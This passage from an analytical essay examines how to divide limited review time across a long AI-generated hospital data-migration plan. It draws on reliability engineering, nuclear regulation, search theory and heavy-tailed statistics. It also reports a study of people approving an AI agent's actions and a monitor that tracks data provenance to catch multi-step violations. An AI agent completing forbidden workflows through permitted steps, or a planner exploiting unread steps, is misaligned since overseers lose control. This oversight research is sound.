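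The theory also gives less support to exhaustive review than it seems to. Perrow says that accidents with a single failed component are far more common than accidents caused by interactions. In his view, all the famous disasters of the 1980s that he discusses, including Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, came from large, avoidable mistakes rather than interactions. A criticality ranking is meant to find such mistakes. And if nobody could have foreseen an interaction, a reviewer who reads every step in turn will probably miss it too. Perrow's own advice is to abandon the most dangerous systems, shrink them, or redesign them with simpler interactions and more slack. He also cites Scott Sagan's argument that redundant safety devices may do more harm than good.

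Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept much of Perrow's diagnosis but call his conclusion too pessimistic. They say he considers only one remedy, redundancy, which does add complexity. Engineers can also remove a hazard or separate the parts that interact. They can limit the damage without predicting every accident, just as ships carry lifeboats although nobody has listed every way a ship can sink. The hospital could switch the old database off and keep it for a year instead of erasing it. That would remove the erasure from the plan, along with every combination of flaws that depends on it, including those no reviewer had thought of.

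### Accidents in which nothing fails

Leveson (2016) argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that an accident can happen even when every part works as designed. The Mars Polar Lander probably crashed because its software mistook a normal signal from the unfolding legs for a touchdown and shut off the engines. The legs and the software both met their specifications. Leveson writes that "safety is a system property, not a component property" and concludes that methods that start from the failure of single parts, such as FMEA, are not suitable for analysing safety.

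Suppose one step in the hospital's plan marks every patient who hasn't visited for five years as inactive, as the records department requested. A later step sends the allergy warnings of all active patients to the pharmacy, as the pharmacy requested. When a patient returns after six years, the pharmacy has no warning for them. Yet both steps are correct, so each has zero chance of a flaw and therefore zero criticality.

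Reading every step wouldn't reliably catch this either, because both steps would pass. The reviewer has to start from the harm, by asking how a patient could be given a drug they are allergic to, and work back through the plan. This may take less time than checking 1,000 steps one by one. Leveson's argument therefore counts against any review that treats steps separately, whether or not it ranks them.

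Long lists of critical items also have a more ordinary problem. Dulac and colleagues report that the Space Shuttle had more than 4,000 components in the two highest criticality categories, which cover failures that could destroy the vehicle. At any time, it was flying with over 3,000 waivers for problems engineers had not fully resolved.

### Ranking combinations

Defenders of ranking reply that they don't have to assume the other steps are sound. Criticality includes the chance that a flaw does harm. A flawed backup does harm only if the erasure is also flawed, and the chance of that is 1%, not zero. The backup and the erasure therefore each have a criticality of 1% × 1% × $20 million = $2,000. (The two figures shouldn't be added, because they describe the same loss.) On this view, the reviewer used the wrong numbers, and the definition doesn't need to change.

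Reliability engineers have a standard way of filling them in. They start with an event they want to prevent, here the permanent loss of the letters, and look for every combination of failures that would cause it. Each combination is a *cut set*. A *minimal cut set* is one that no longer causes the event if you remove any of its members. The backup and the erasure form a minimal cut set. Adding a misspelt login gives a cut set that isn't minimal, because the login makes no difference.

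*Importance measures* then show how much each step contributes to the chance of the event. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, defined such measures to assess the containment and safety functions of nuclear reactors. Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, includes helping to focus reviews among their uses, though he warns that the literature doesn't always define them consistently. Three are common:

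- The *Birnbaum* measure is the chance of the event if the step is certainly flawed, minus the chance if the step is certainly sound. Borgonovo dates it to 1969.
- The *Fussell-Vesely* measure is roughly the share of the event's total probability that comes from cut sets containing the step.
- *Risk achievement worth* is the chance of the event if the step is certainly flawed, divided by the chance as things stand.

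For the hospital's pair, the chance of the event is currently 0.0001. It rises to 0.01 if the backup is certainly flawed, because only the erasure then has to go wrong, and falls to zero if the backup is certainly sound. The backup's Birnbaum measure is therefore 0.01, its Fussell-Vesely measure is 100%, and its risk achievement worth is 0.01 ÷ 0.0001 = 100. The erasure has the same values. A reviewer who uses these measures will notice both steps, although they scored zero on the one-at-a-time list.

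The measures can disagree. Suppose that another step changes the encryption key that protects both the old database and its backup. If it loses the key, nobody can read either, so this step is a minimal cut set by itself. Its chance of a flaw is only 1 in 20,000. The total chance of losing the letters is now about 0.00015, and the measures are:

| | Backup | Erasure | Key change |
|---|---|---|---|
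| Chance of a flaw | 1% | 1% | 0.005% |
| Birnbaum | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| Fussell-Vesely | 67% | 67% | 33% |
| Risk achievement worth | 67 | 67 | 6,667 |

The Fussell-Vesely measure ranks the backup and the erasure highest, because two-thirds of the current risk involves them. The other two measures rank the key change highest, because a flaw there would mean losing the letters. A reviewer who trusts the 1-in-20,000 estimate has more to gain from checking the backup, but one who suspects the true figure is 1 in 200 should start with the key change.

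Nuclear regulators use the measures in much this way. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) writes in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* that plants sort equipment into categories, usually by Fussell-Vesely importance and risk achievement worth, and then decide what special treatment each category needs. An expert panel makes the final decision on the categories. However, nobody calculates how much the special treatment reduces accident risk.

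Cut sets also reduce the amount of review needed. The hospital loses something only if both steps are flawed, so the reviewer can protect it by checking either one. If an hour spent checking the backup cuts the chance of missing a flaw there to 3%, it removes 97% of the danger from that pair, even if nobody checks the erasure.

### Half a million pairs

All of this requires somebody to know that the backup and the erasure belong together. A plan with 1,000 steps has 499,500 pairs of steps and about 166 million triples. At one second each, checking the pairs would take 139 hours, more than three times the review budget, and checking the triples would take over five years without a break.

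The risk from those pairs depends on how many are like the backup and the erasure. If one pair in 10,000 is, the plan has about 50 of them. At $2,000 each, the expected loss is $100,000, five times the criticality of the allergy-code conversion. If only one in a million is, the expected loss is about $1,000, and the reviewer can ignore pairs. The hospital doesn't have the data to determine which rate is closer to the true one.

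The problem gets worse as plans get longer. A 100-step plan has 4,950 pairs of steps, and a 1,000-step plan has 499,500, about a hundred times as many. The share of pairs that are dangerous probably falls as a plan grows, because steps that are far apart seldom touch the same data. But that share would have to fall to about a tenth for the number of dangerous pairs to grow only as fast as the plan.

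An even review works well for pairs that nobody has identified. A reviewer who has a 30% chance of missing each flaw, independently of the others, will miss both flaws in a pair only 9% of the time. A reviewer who reads just the top 20 steps reads neither step in 479,710 pairs, or 96% of the total. This is perhaps the best argument for reviewing every step, because it doesn't depend on knowing which steps are connected.

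In practice nobody would search all the pairs. An analyst could start from the loss of the letters, ask what would have to go wrong to cause it, and soon arrive at the backup. Software could also list the steps that touch the same data. If each step shared data with ten others, there would be 5,000 pairs. Checking them at a minute each would still take 83 hours, but most would need only a glance. Working backwards, however, covers only the losses that someone thought of at the start.

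It also tends to leave out errors in the design of the safeguards. *Engineering a Safer World* describes a US Air Force system with a main relief valve and a spare. An extensive analysis had correctly found that both were unlikely to fail at once. But the indicator light showed only that power had reached the main valve, so when that valve stayed shut, the operator had no reason to open the spare, and there was an explosion. A backup program that reports "complete" whenever it finishes running, even if the backup can't be read, would mislead the hospital in the same way.

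Leveson also objects that people who estimate a system's risk tend to multiply small probabilities as if the events were independent. The events often share a cause, so the results are unrealistically small. Suppose the AI planner has no record that the scanned letters are on a separate server. It may leave that server out of the backup and then, for the same reason, erase it too early. If half of all flawed backups came with a flawed erasure, the chance of losing the letters would be 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 50 times the earlier figure, and the expected loss would be $100,000 instead of $2,000. The risk achievement worth of the backup would still be 100, because the numerator and denominator of the ratio would both rise by the same factor.

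### Approving one action at a time

Hossain and colleagues, in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, provide some direct evidence on how people handle harm that builds up over several steps. They studied people who approve or refuse an AI agent's actions. In the cases of most interest, the user has allowed the action, but because of what the agent did earlier, it brings about a result the user has ruled out.

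The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, six about legitimate requests and six about unsafe ones, for 960 in total. The tasks involved email, documents and purchasing, and had at most 12 steps. The first interface showed a short description of the action. The second added its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant events and stated their combined consequence in a sentence, without saying whether it broke the user's rules.

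| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People who saw only a short description approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Most of the improvement came from giving them more information, which lowered the figure to 32.5%. Stating the consequence may have lowered it further. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimate a reduction of 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but their 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The statement made no difference for unsafe requests that depended on a connection across several steps,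 where people approved 7 of 30 with either interface. The researchers suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain a chain of events.

The groups of volunteers were small, and the researchers did not register their analysis in advance. Half of the requests were unsafe, whereas a working reviewer might see one in a hundred and pay less attention. The study also didn't test whether reviewers would do better if they looked at fewer actions. It does suggest that a full record doesn't guarantee a good decision, since people who had the whole log, for tasks of 12 steps or fewer, still approved about a third of the unsafe requests.

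A second experiment, on software, isolates the effect of history more cleanly. The researchers built a monitor that tracks where each piece of data came from and checks the agent's next action against the user's rules. It caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. Without its record of what had accumulated over those steps, it caught 16.

However, people who saw the log or the combined consequence took at least twice as long per decision as those who saw a short description. If the same held for the hospital's plan, a reviewer with 40 hours could review at most half as many steps this way, and would have to choose which ones.

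## The case for ranking steps and still checking the rest

A reviewer could also rank the steps, spend most of the 40 hours on those at the top, and keep some time for the others in case the ranking is wrong. Deciding how much time to keep is difficult because checking a staff login leaves less time for the allergy codes.

US nuclear regulators combine ranking with a minimum standard for low-ranked equipment. Their rules don't cover how to divide a fixed number of hours, but a theory from naval search does.

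### Risk estimates as one input

Suppose the owner of a nuclear plant wants to test some valves less often because the plant's risk model ranks them as unimportant. If that changes the requirements the plant is licensed under, the owner may need approval from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, describes what the owner should show. The change should meet current regulations (or come with a request for an exemption), preserve defence in depth, and keep sufficient safety margins. Any increase in risk should be small, and the owner should monitor the results.

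Only the limit on risk depends mainly on a calculation. The owner estimates how much the change would raise the *core damage frequency*, which is the expected number of accidents per year of operation that would badly damage the reactor's core.

| Increase per reactor-year | NRC's usual response |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Considers the change without requiring the plant's total |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
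| More than 1 in 100,000 | Doesn't normally consider it |

The limits for a large early release of radioactive material are ten times lower. The NRC treats all these boundaries as approximate and calls the results "one input into the decisionmaking". A change can pass this test and still fail another. For example, if an owner wanted to replace an automatic safety device with a staff procedure, the NRC might object that the plant would depend too much on people following procedures, even if the calculated risk barely moved. The hospital would make a similar change if it dropped the automatic comparison of the two sets of records and asked staff to watch for missing patients.

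The NRC says it could have let owners drop every measure that wasn't needed for adequate protection. It chose a stricter policy because risk estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep emerging, even in a mature industry. The models also leave out some risks, such as the effect of a company's management on the risk at its plant, which nobody can yet calculate. The NRC relies on defence in depth partly to cover unforeseen failures.

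The NRC also warns that when importance is measured one item at a time, every part of a system can score low even though the system as a whole matters. It generally treats equipment as highly significant unless there is compelling evidence otherwise. The hospital would find that default hard to copy. With no records of how often each kind of step goes wrong, it might have to put most of the plan in the top group, and the ranking would then save very little time.

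The NRC's monitoring is easier to copy. The NRC's main worry is that relaxing the rules for a large class of equipment could cause more failures than expected, so it prefers a slow, phased change when the analysis is uncertain. The hospital could move one ward's records first and watch for problems for two weeks. That might reveal flaws no reviewer would notice on paper, but it wouldn't help with a step the hospital can only do once, such as erasing the old database.

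### Two tests and four classes

Plant owners can relax requirements for many items at once under *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components*, a 2004 regulation better known as 10 CFR 50.69. It sorts equipment with two separate tests. The older test asks whether an item is *safety-related*, which roughly means that the plant relies on it in the accidents it was designed to withstand. The newer one asks whether an item is *safety-significant*, meaning that its loss could seriously affect defence in depth, safety margins or risk. Together they give four Risk-Informed Safety Classes, or RISCs:

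| Class | Safety-related? | Safety-significant? | What the owner must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISC-1 | Yes | Yes | Keep meeting the existing requirements, confirm that the item's treatment supports the performance the ranking assumes, and monitor it |
| RISC-2 | No | Yes | Confirm that the item's treatment supports the assumed performance, and monitor it |
| RISC-3 | Yes | No | Inspect and test it periodically and correct faults, with an exemption from many stricter requirements |
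| RISC-4 | No | No | Nothing in place of the requirements that the rule lifts |

The hospital could replace the older test with a rule that a person must approve anything irreversible, and the newer one with a criticality ranking. Both would flag erasing the old database. Only the ranking would flag the allergy-code conversion, because the hospital can rerun it but a flaw could kill someone. Only the rule would flag deleting temporary export files, which is irreversible but almost harmless, and neither would flag creating a staff login. Using both tests catches the allergy codes and keeps a basic check on steps that the ranking would dismiss.

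The expert panel that assigns the classes must have expertise in risk assessment, safety analysis, plant operation and two kinds of engineering. It has to classify whole systems, so the owner can't pick out only the parts it wants to stop testing. At least once every two refuelling outages, the owner must review operating experience and update the classes if necessary. Inspections of low-ranked RISC-3 items also test the ranking, because the owner must adjust the items' class or treatment if they turn out to be less reliable than the analysis assumed.

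The NRC may soon rely more on calculated risk. In July 2026 it proposed to let owners use risk estimates to show that a change doesn't need prior approval, for example because it would raise the core damage frequency by less than 5 in 10 million per reactor-year. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the agency says this would supplement the existing basis for licensing and not replace it. Under draft guidance for the same proposal, designers wouldn't normally have to evaluate an accident if the event that starts it happens less than once in a million reactor-years.

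In *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported the proposal overall and noted that it still requires defence in depth and safety margins. But the committee warned that removing detailed requirements could create new weaknesses. It also suggested limits on consequences, because the draft guidance sorts events by frequency.

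### Dividing the hours

Bernard Koopman studied how to divide a limited amount of searching among the places where a lost object might be. His *The Optimum Distribution of Effort* (1953) gave its name to the problem, which also applies to flaws in a plan. Suppose that *h* hours spent on a step find a flaw in it with probability

1 − exp(−*h*/τ)

Here τ (tau) is the time a reviewer would need to find 63% of flaws. The reviewer would find 86% in twice that time and 95% in three times that time, so each extra minute yields fewer flaws than the one before.

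Each step has a weight, *w*, equal to its criticality before review. After *h* hours of review on a step, its remaining weight is *w* × exp(−*h*/τ), which is the harm the hospital should still expect from it. Each further minute on a step removes a fixed fraction of its remaining weight, so the reviewer should always work on the step with the most weight left. They start with the heaviest step and continue until its weight equals that of the next heaviest. Then they work on both, keeping their weights equal, until they reach the weight of the third, and so on.

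When the time runs out, every step they have worked on has the same weight left. Call this the cut-off, *c*. Setting *w* × exp(−*h*/τ) equal to *c* and solving for *h* gives the best division:

*h* = τ × ln(*w*/*c*) if *w* is greater than *c*, and *h* = 0 otherwise

The review budget determines *c*. Review time grows with the logarithm of weight, so a step that weighs 100 times as much as another gets only 4.6τ more time.

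Koopman's problem has one lost object, while a plan may have many flaws, but the formula still works because the harm removed from separate steps adds up. Iida (1984) studied a similar version in which the searcher looks through separate boxes, each with its own reward. If some steps take longer to check than others, the reviewer should compare each step's remaining weight divided by its τ. A step that weighs 150 but takes twice as long to check should come after one that weighs 100.

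### A worked example

Suppose ten steps of the hospital's plan weigh 100 each and the other 990 weigh 1 each, for a total of 1,990. If one unit of weight is worth $200, each heavy step is as critical as the allergy-code conversion. The review budget of 100τ is 40 hours, so τ is 24 minutes.

| Division | Each heavy step | Each light step | Weight left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal time | 2.4 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 1,801 |
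| Top ten only | 4 hours | None | 990 |
| Best division | 1 hour 52 minutes | 78 seconds | 947 |

To find the best division, choose *c* so that the times add up to the budget:

10 × ln(100/*c*) + 990 × ln(1/*c*) = 100

This gives *c* = 0.947. All 1,000 steps end up with 0.947 left, for a total of 947.

Reviewing every step equally does badly because a reviewer finds less than 10% of a step's flaws in 2.4 minutes. Reviewing only the top ten steps removes almost all of their weight, but the last two hours on each accomplish little. The best division moves that time to the light steps, which get more than 21 of the 40 hours. This improves on the top-ten rule by only 4%, or about $8,500 of expected harm. If the reviewer had 18 hours instead of 40, the best division would skip the light steps entirely.

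### What a quick check catches

This division is best only if the weights are right. In search theory, the probabilities describe the searcher's beliefs about where the object is. Hong (2022), in *On several properties of uniformly optimal search plans*, writes that there is no true distribution for the searcher to discover. The hospital's weights are also only estimates.

Suppose that two of the 990 light steps actually weigh 100 each, and the reviewer doesn't know it. The top-ten rule now leaves 1,188 units, and the division that looked best leaves 1,135, so checking everything quickly saves 53. The saving is small because a 78-second check finds only about 5% of flaws, which removes only 10 of the 200 units in the two misplaced steps. If the reviewer had known about both steps, the best division would have left 956 units, saving another 179.

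Knowing that two steps were misplaced, without knowing which, would not help much. The average light step would then weigh 1.2 instead of 1, and the best division of time would give each light step 80 seconds instead of 78. That division would still leave about 1,135.

A quick check also does little to protect against dangerous pairs of steps. A reviewer who spends 78 seconds on each step will miss both flaws in a pair of light steps about 90% of the time. The even review in the earlier example missed both only 9% of the time, but that figure depends on the reviewer being able to find 70% of flaws in 2.4 minutes.

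The formula may also overstate what a quick check can do, because it assumes that the reviewer can find flaws from the first second. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, considered this kind of formula fairly realistic for many military searches but said it had definite drawbacks elsewhere. If a reviewer needs two minutes to understand what a step is for, spending 78 seconds on each light step finds nothing. The division that looked best would then leave about 1,000, slightly worse than reviewing only the top ten. Spending 11 minutes on each of about 116 light steps would be better, leaving about 964. Picking those steps at random would also make it harder for a planner to predict which ones nobody will read.

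### Spending time on the ranking

An hour spent improving the ranking can therefore be worth more than an hour of review. Suppose the reviewer spends ten of the 40 hours rechecking which steps are critical. If they find both misplaced steps, the best use of the remaining 30 hours leaves 980, which is 155 less than before. If they find neither, it leaves 1,164, which is 29 more. The ten hours are worth spending if the chance of finding both is above about one in six. If the reviewer were certain to find both, they could spend nearly 30 hours on the search and still leave no more than before.

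The reviewer might also spend the 78 seconds on each light step asking whether a flaw there could do serious harm, instead of whether the step is correct. Suppose this catches no flaws but reveals both misplaced steps. Dividing the remaining time among the 12 heavy steps would leave about 1,013, compared with 1,135 when the reviewer looked for flaws. The quick check would then be more useful for testing the ranking than for finding flaws, much like the inspections of RISC-3 equipment. However, this depends on whether people can judge criticality in 78 seconds.

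Both calculations assume there are misplaced steps to find. If the ranking was already right, spending ten hours on it would raise the weight left from 947 to about 971. That loss is small compared with the possible gain, which is a reason to recheck the ranking even when it looks sound.

A reviewer could instead spend time making the review faster. *Search with Improvements of Detection Rates* (1987) studies a searcher who can either look for an object or improve the chance of spotting it. If the hospital spent ten hours on software that halved τ for every step, the remaining 30 hours would leave 901 instead of 947. This assumes the original ranking was right.

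### If review is quick

All of these results depend on how long it takes to check a step. Earlier, an even review found 70% of flaws in 2.4 minutes per step, which means that τ was about two minutes. The 40 hours are then worth 1,200τ instead of 100τ, and the comparison looks very different:

| Weight left | τ = 24 minutes | τ = 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal time | 1,801 | 599 |
| Top ten only | 990 | 990 |
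| Best division | 947 | 315 |
| Top ten only, two steps misplaced | 1,188 | 1,188 |
| Best division, two steps misplaced | 1,135 | 378 |
| Best division, both steps put right | 956 | 318 |

When review is quick, the top-ten rule is the worst choice, because the reviewer spends hours on steps that need only minutes. The best division gives each light step about 2.3 minutes and each heavy step about 11.5, which is close to an even review with a few seconds moved from each light step to the heavy ones. Checking everything also protects the hospital when the ranking is wrong. With two steps misplaced, it saves 810 units compared with the top-ten rule, and correcting the ranking saves only another 60.

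The hospital could estimate τ by planting known flaws in a few steps and timing how long reviewers take to find them. The estimate would probably vary with the kind of flaw. A reviewer might spot a misspelt login in seconds but need an hour to notice that a date conversion fails only for patients born before 1970. If so, a quick pass through the whole plan would catch most of the obvious flaws, and the reviewer could keep the long checks for steps where a subtle flaw would do serious harm.

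## Whether heavy-tailed consequences cancel the effect of length

Suppose the hospital's plan grows from 1,000 steps to 10,000, and the reviewer can still examine only 20 closely. Those 20 might still account for most of the possible harm if criticality has a *heavy tail*, meaning that rare, very large values make up much of the total. Most of the added steps would then add little to the possible harm.

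A heavy tail helps the reviewed steps cover a larger share of the plan's total criticality, but the chance that a ruinous flaw gets through still grows with the plan's length. Whether the heavy tail solves the reviewer's problem therefore depends on which of these two measures the hospital wants to know.

### The share that the top steps hold

The usual model of a heavy tail is a *power law*:

P(criticality > *x*) = (*x*₀/*x*)^α

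Here *x*₀ is the criticality of the least critical step, and α is the *tail index*. If α is 2, steps above $10,000 are a hundredth as common as steps above $1,000. If α is 1, they are a tenth as common, so the tail is heavier.

To find the share held by the top fraction *p* of steps, first find the cut-off that a step exceeds with probability *p*. Solving the formula gives *x*₀ × *p*^(−1/α). In a power law with α above 1, the average of all values above any level is α/(α − 1) times that level. The top steps therefore average α/(α − 1) times the cut-off, and all the steps together average α/(α − 1) times *x*₀. Dividing one by the other and multiplying by *p* gives:

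share held by the top *p* = *p*^(1 − 1/α)

*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives the same rule for wealth and says the richest 20% of Americans hold about 86% of it. The paper's exponent is one higher than the tail index, so its value of 2.1 for American wealth is an α of 1.1 here. *Foundations of Descriptive and Inferential Statistics* (2013) notes that the 80/20 rule, under which a fifth of the items account for four-fifths of the total, holds exactly when α is ln 5/ln 4, or about 1.16.

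Suppose the average step in the hospital's plan has a criticality of $400, about the same as in the worked example with ten heavy steps, and the reviewer covers the top 20 steps whatever the plan's length:

| Steps | Total criticality | Covered, α = 1.5 | Not covered, α = 1.5 | Covered, α = 1.16 | Not covered, α = 1.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $40,000 | 58% | $17,000 | 80% | $8,000 |
| 1,000 | $400,000 | 27% | $291,000 | 58% | $167,000 |
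| 10,000 | $4 million | 13% | $3.5 million | 42% | $2.3 million |

The heavier tail slows the loss of coverage. Lengthening a plan from 100 steps to 10,000 cuts the share covered to less than a quarter of its starting value when α is 1.5, but only to about half when α is 1.16. Even so, the unreviewed amount grows faster than the plan in both cases. To keep the share constant, the reviewer has to cover a constant fraction of the steps, so a plan ten times as long needs ten times as many steps reviewed.

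In the earlier comparison, reading only the top 20 of 1,000 steps beat an even review when those steps carried more than 72% of the criticality. Under a power law, that requires α to be below about 1.09. If 20% of the steps carried 80% of the criticality, the top 20 steps would fall short of the 72% threshold, although that threshold assumed a fast reviewer.

A typical plan will also be less concentrated than the formula suggests. Taleb and Douady (2014), in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, simulated samples from a power law with α = 1.1. By the formula, the top 1% should hold 66% of the total, but its average share was 41% in samples of 1,000 values and 61% in samples of 100 million. Most samples contain none of the enormous values that the formula allows for, and those that do can't raise the average enough to compensate, because no share can exceed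 100%. For a hospital, the formula is still about right for the total dollars at stake over many plans, because the rare plan with an enormous step contributes so much of that total. But it overstates how much of the money at stake in an ordinary plan the top 20 steps will cover.

Uncertainty about α has the opposite effect, raising the expected share. If the hospital thinks α is equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.8, the top 20 of 1,000 steps would hold either 52% or 18% of the total, which averages 35%. The middle value of 1.5 gives only 27%. Taleb and Douady prove that this always happens, because the share rises more when α falls than it drops when α rises by the same amount.

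Criticality may not follow a power law. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives several examples of very uneven quantities that don't, such as the number of sightings of different bird species, which probably has a *lognormal* distribution, meaning that the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. If the natural logarithm of criticality had a standard deviation of 2, the top 20 steps would hold 88% of the total in a 100-step plan, compared with 80% under the 80/20 rule, but only 48% at 1,000 steps and 19% at 10,000. So two distributions that look equally concentrated at one plan length can differ a lot at another.

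### If the average keeps growing

The formula fails when α is 1 or less, because the average criticality then has no fixed value. Any actual plan has an average, but as a plan gets longer, it occasionally gains a step so critical that the average jumps, so the average never settles.

In a plan with *n* steps, about one step should exceed the criticality level that any given step exceeds with probability 1/*n*. Under the power law, that level is *x*₀ × *n*^(1/α), which gives a rough estimate for the most critical step. If α is 1.5, making the plan ten times longer makes its top step about 4.6 times as critical, while the total grows tenfold, so the top step's share shrinks. If α is 0.8, the top step becomes about 18 times as critical, and the total grows at the same rate.

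Mathematicians have studied how much the largest value contributes to a sum since Darling's *The influence of the maximum term* (1952), which considered tails so heavy that the largest value makes up almost the whole sum. Nguyen's *Contribution of the Extreme Term in the Sum of Samples* (2018) summarises the later results. The largest value's share shrinks to zero exactly when the mean is finite. When α is below 1, the total is on average 1/(1 − α) times the largest value, however many values there are, which is five times when α is 0.8 and twice when α is 0.5.

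Heavy-tailed consequences are the best case for triage when it is judged by the share of criticality it covers. With α at 0.8, the top 20 steps of a very long plan would typically hold roughly two-thirds of its criticality, and making the plan longer would barely reduce that share. But the total still grows with length: if it is $400,000 at 1,000 steps, it will typically be about $7 million at 10,000, with about a third of that uncovered. The uncovered amount therefore grows even faster than it did with a lighter tail.

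Planning ahead also becomes much harder. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) reviews how standard methods fail when losses have no finite mean, and warns against using them in such cases. For example, Expected Shortfall, a measure regulators use to decide how much capital a bank should hold, can be infinite. A hospital would have a similar problem if it budgeted for a longer plan using the average loss per step from its past plans, because that average would tend to be too low.

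### A limit on the possible harm

A hospital can lose only a finite amount of money, so the previous case seems irrelevant. If the harm from any step is capped, the mean is finite, and the top step's share shrinks toward zero as the plan gets longer.

But the plan may have to be very long for a cap to matter. Suppose that α is 0.8, the least critical step has a criticality of $10, and no step's criticality can exceed $1 million. The most critical step reaches the cap when *n*^(1/0.8) is about 100,000, which happens at 10,000 steps. With a cap of $100 million, it happens at about 400,000 steps. Shorter plans would mostly behave as if there were no cap.

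That makes past records misleading. In *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, Taleb and Cirillo (2015) point out that losses with a very high upper limit can appear from the data to have an infinite mean. They propose transforming the data to remove the limit smoothly, studying the tail of the result, and then reversing the transformation to find the true mean. This method still requires knowing roughly where the limit is.

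Once a plan is long enough that its top 20 steps are all close to the cap, those steps can't get much more critical. Total criticality keeps growing in proportion to length, so making the plan ten times as long cuts the top 20's share to about a tenth of what it was. A cap limits the hospital's losses but makes concentrating review on a fixed number of steps less effective.

Losses from the whole plan may also have a limit, because a hospital can only go bankrupt once. If one flaw is enough to close it, a second adds no further loss, so adding up the criticality of the steps is of little use. The hospital needs to know how likely the plan is to contain at least one such flaw.

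### The chance of a ruinous flaw

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) distinguishes between harm, which a system can recover from, and ruin, which it can't. A system that repeatedly takes even a small chance of ruin is almost certain to be ruined eventually. The paper reserves its strictest precautions for dangers to society as a whole, which don't include damage to a hospital's records, but the same arithmetic applies to a plan in which many steps each carry a small chance of ruin.

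Suppose the harm that a flaw could do follows a power law with tail index α, starting at $1,000, and a loss of $1 million would ruin the hospital. The chance that a given step is potentially ruinous is then 1,000^(−α), which is about 3 in 100,000 if α is 1.5 and about 33 in 100,000 if α is 1.16. On average, a 10,000-step plan would have 0.3 such steps with the higher α and 3.3 with the lower, and a 100,000-step plan would have ten times as many in both cases. The tail index changes how common these steps are, but their expected number still grows in proportion to the plan's length as long as all steps come from the same distribution. In this example, the heavier tail improves the reviewer's coverage but also makes potentially ruinous steps about ten times as common.

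*Large deviations for random walks under subexponentiality* (2008) gives a more general version of this result for sums of heavy-tailed values. The chance that a sum of *n* values exceeds some very high level is approximately *n* times the chance that a single value does, because one huge value is usually responsible, and it could be any of the *n*. This supports triage, since a reviewer worried about ruin should look for single disastrous steps rather than an accumulation of small losses. The factor of *n* means that longer plans have more places for such a step to be.

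Suppose 2% of the steps in the hospital's plan are critical, and the reviewer finds and reviews all of them. Each reviewed step has a 0.3% chance of an undetected flaw, as in the original calculation. The chance that no critical step has one is:

| Steps | Critical steps | Miss rate stays at 30% | Review budget stays at 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 94% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 55% | 30% |
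| 100,000 | 2,000 | 0.2% | Almost zero |

Without triage, the chance that the plan had no undetected flaw fell below one half at 231 steps. If only flaws in critical steps count, that happens at about 11,500 steps. Triage lets the hospital use plans fifty times as long because only one step in fifty is critical. That may be enough for many plans, but the chance still decays exponentially with length.

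The last column is for a reviewer who needs 24 minutes to find 63% of the flaws in a step. Forty hours is ample for 20 critical steps, but with 200 it allows only 12 minutes each, and the reviewer misses 61% of the flaws. To keep the miss rate at 30%, the reviewer needs ten times as many hours for a plan ten times as long.

Giving critical steps even more review time can stop the chance from falling. To keep it at 94%, the miss rate has to fall to 3% with 200 critical steps and to 0.3% with 2,000. At the same reviewing speed, that would take about 10 hours for the 1,000-step plan, 280 hours for 10,000 steps and 4,600 hours for 100,000. This assumes that spending more time always finds more flaws, which won't be true of flaws that the reviewer doesn't understand.

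### If critical steps become rarer

All of this assumes that the proportion of critical steps stays the same as plans get longer. If that proportion falls, the decay can be much slower.

*The principle of a single big jump* extends the result about sums to values that are not alike. Each value gets a weight based on how likely it is to be huge, or zero if it is never huge. The chance that the sum is very large is then proportional to the total weight. Creating a staff login, for example, would have a weight of zero, so adding a thousand more logins would leave the chance of ruin unchanged. A plan's chance of avoiding ruin does not decay exponentially with the number of steps if the total weight grows more slowly than that number.

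Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, make this kind of argument about the text that language models write. A model writes one *token* at a time, which is a word or part of a word. A common pessimistic argument applies length-driven decay to tokens and concludes that long answers are hopeless. Arbuzov and colleagues reply that only some tokens matter much. They separate *n* tokens into *k* key ones, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and *n* − *k* others that grammar and context largely determine:

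P(correct) ≈ (1 − *e*_key)^*k* × (1 − *e*_non)^(*n* − *k*)

Here *e*_key is the error rate for key tokens and *e*_non is the error rate for the rest. If *e*_non is close enough to zero, the growth of *k* determines how the chance of a correct answer changes as *n* increases. Arbuzov and colleagues consider three possibilities. If *k* grows with the logarithm of *n*, the chance falls as a power of *n*. If *k* grows with the square root of *n*, it falls as a *stretched exponential*, which is faster than a power of *n* but slower than ordinary exponential decay. If *k* stops growing at some maximum, the chance stops falling.

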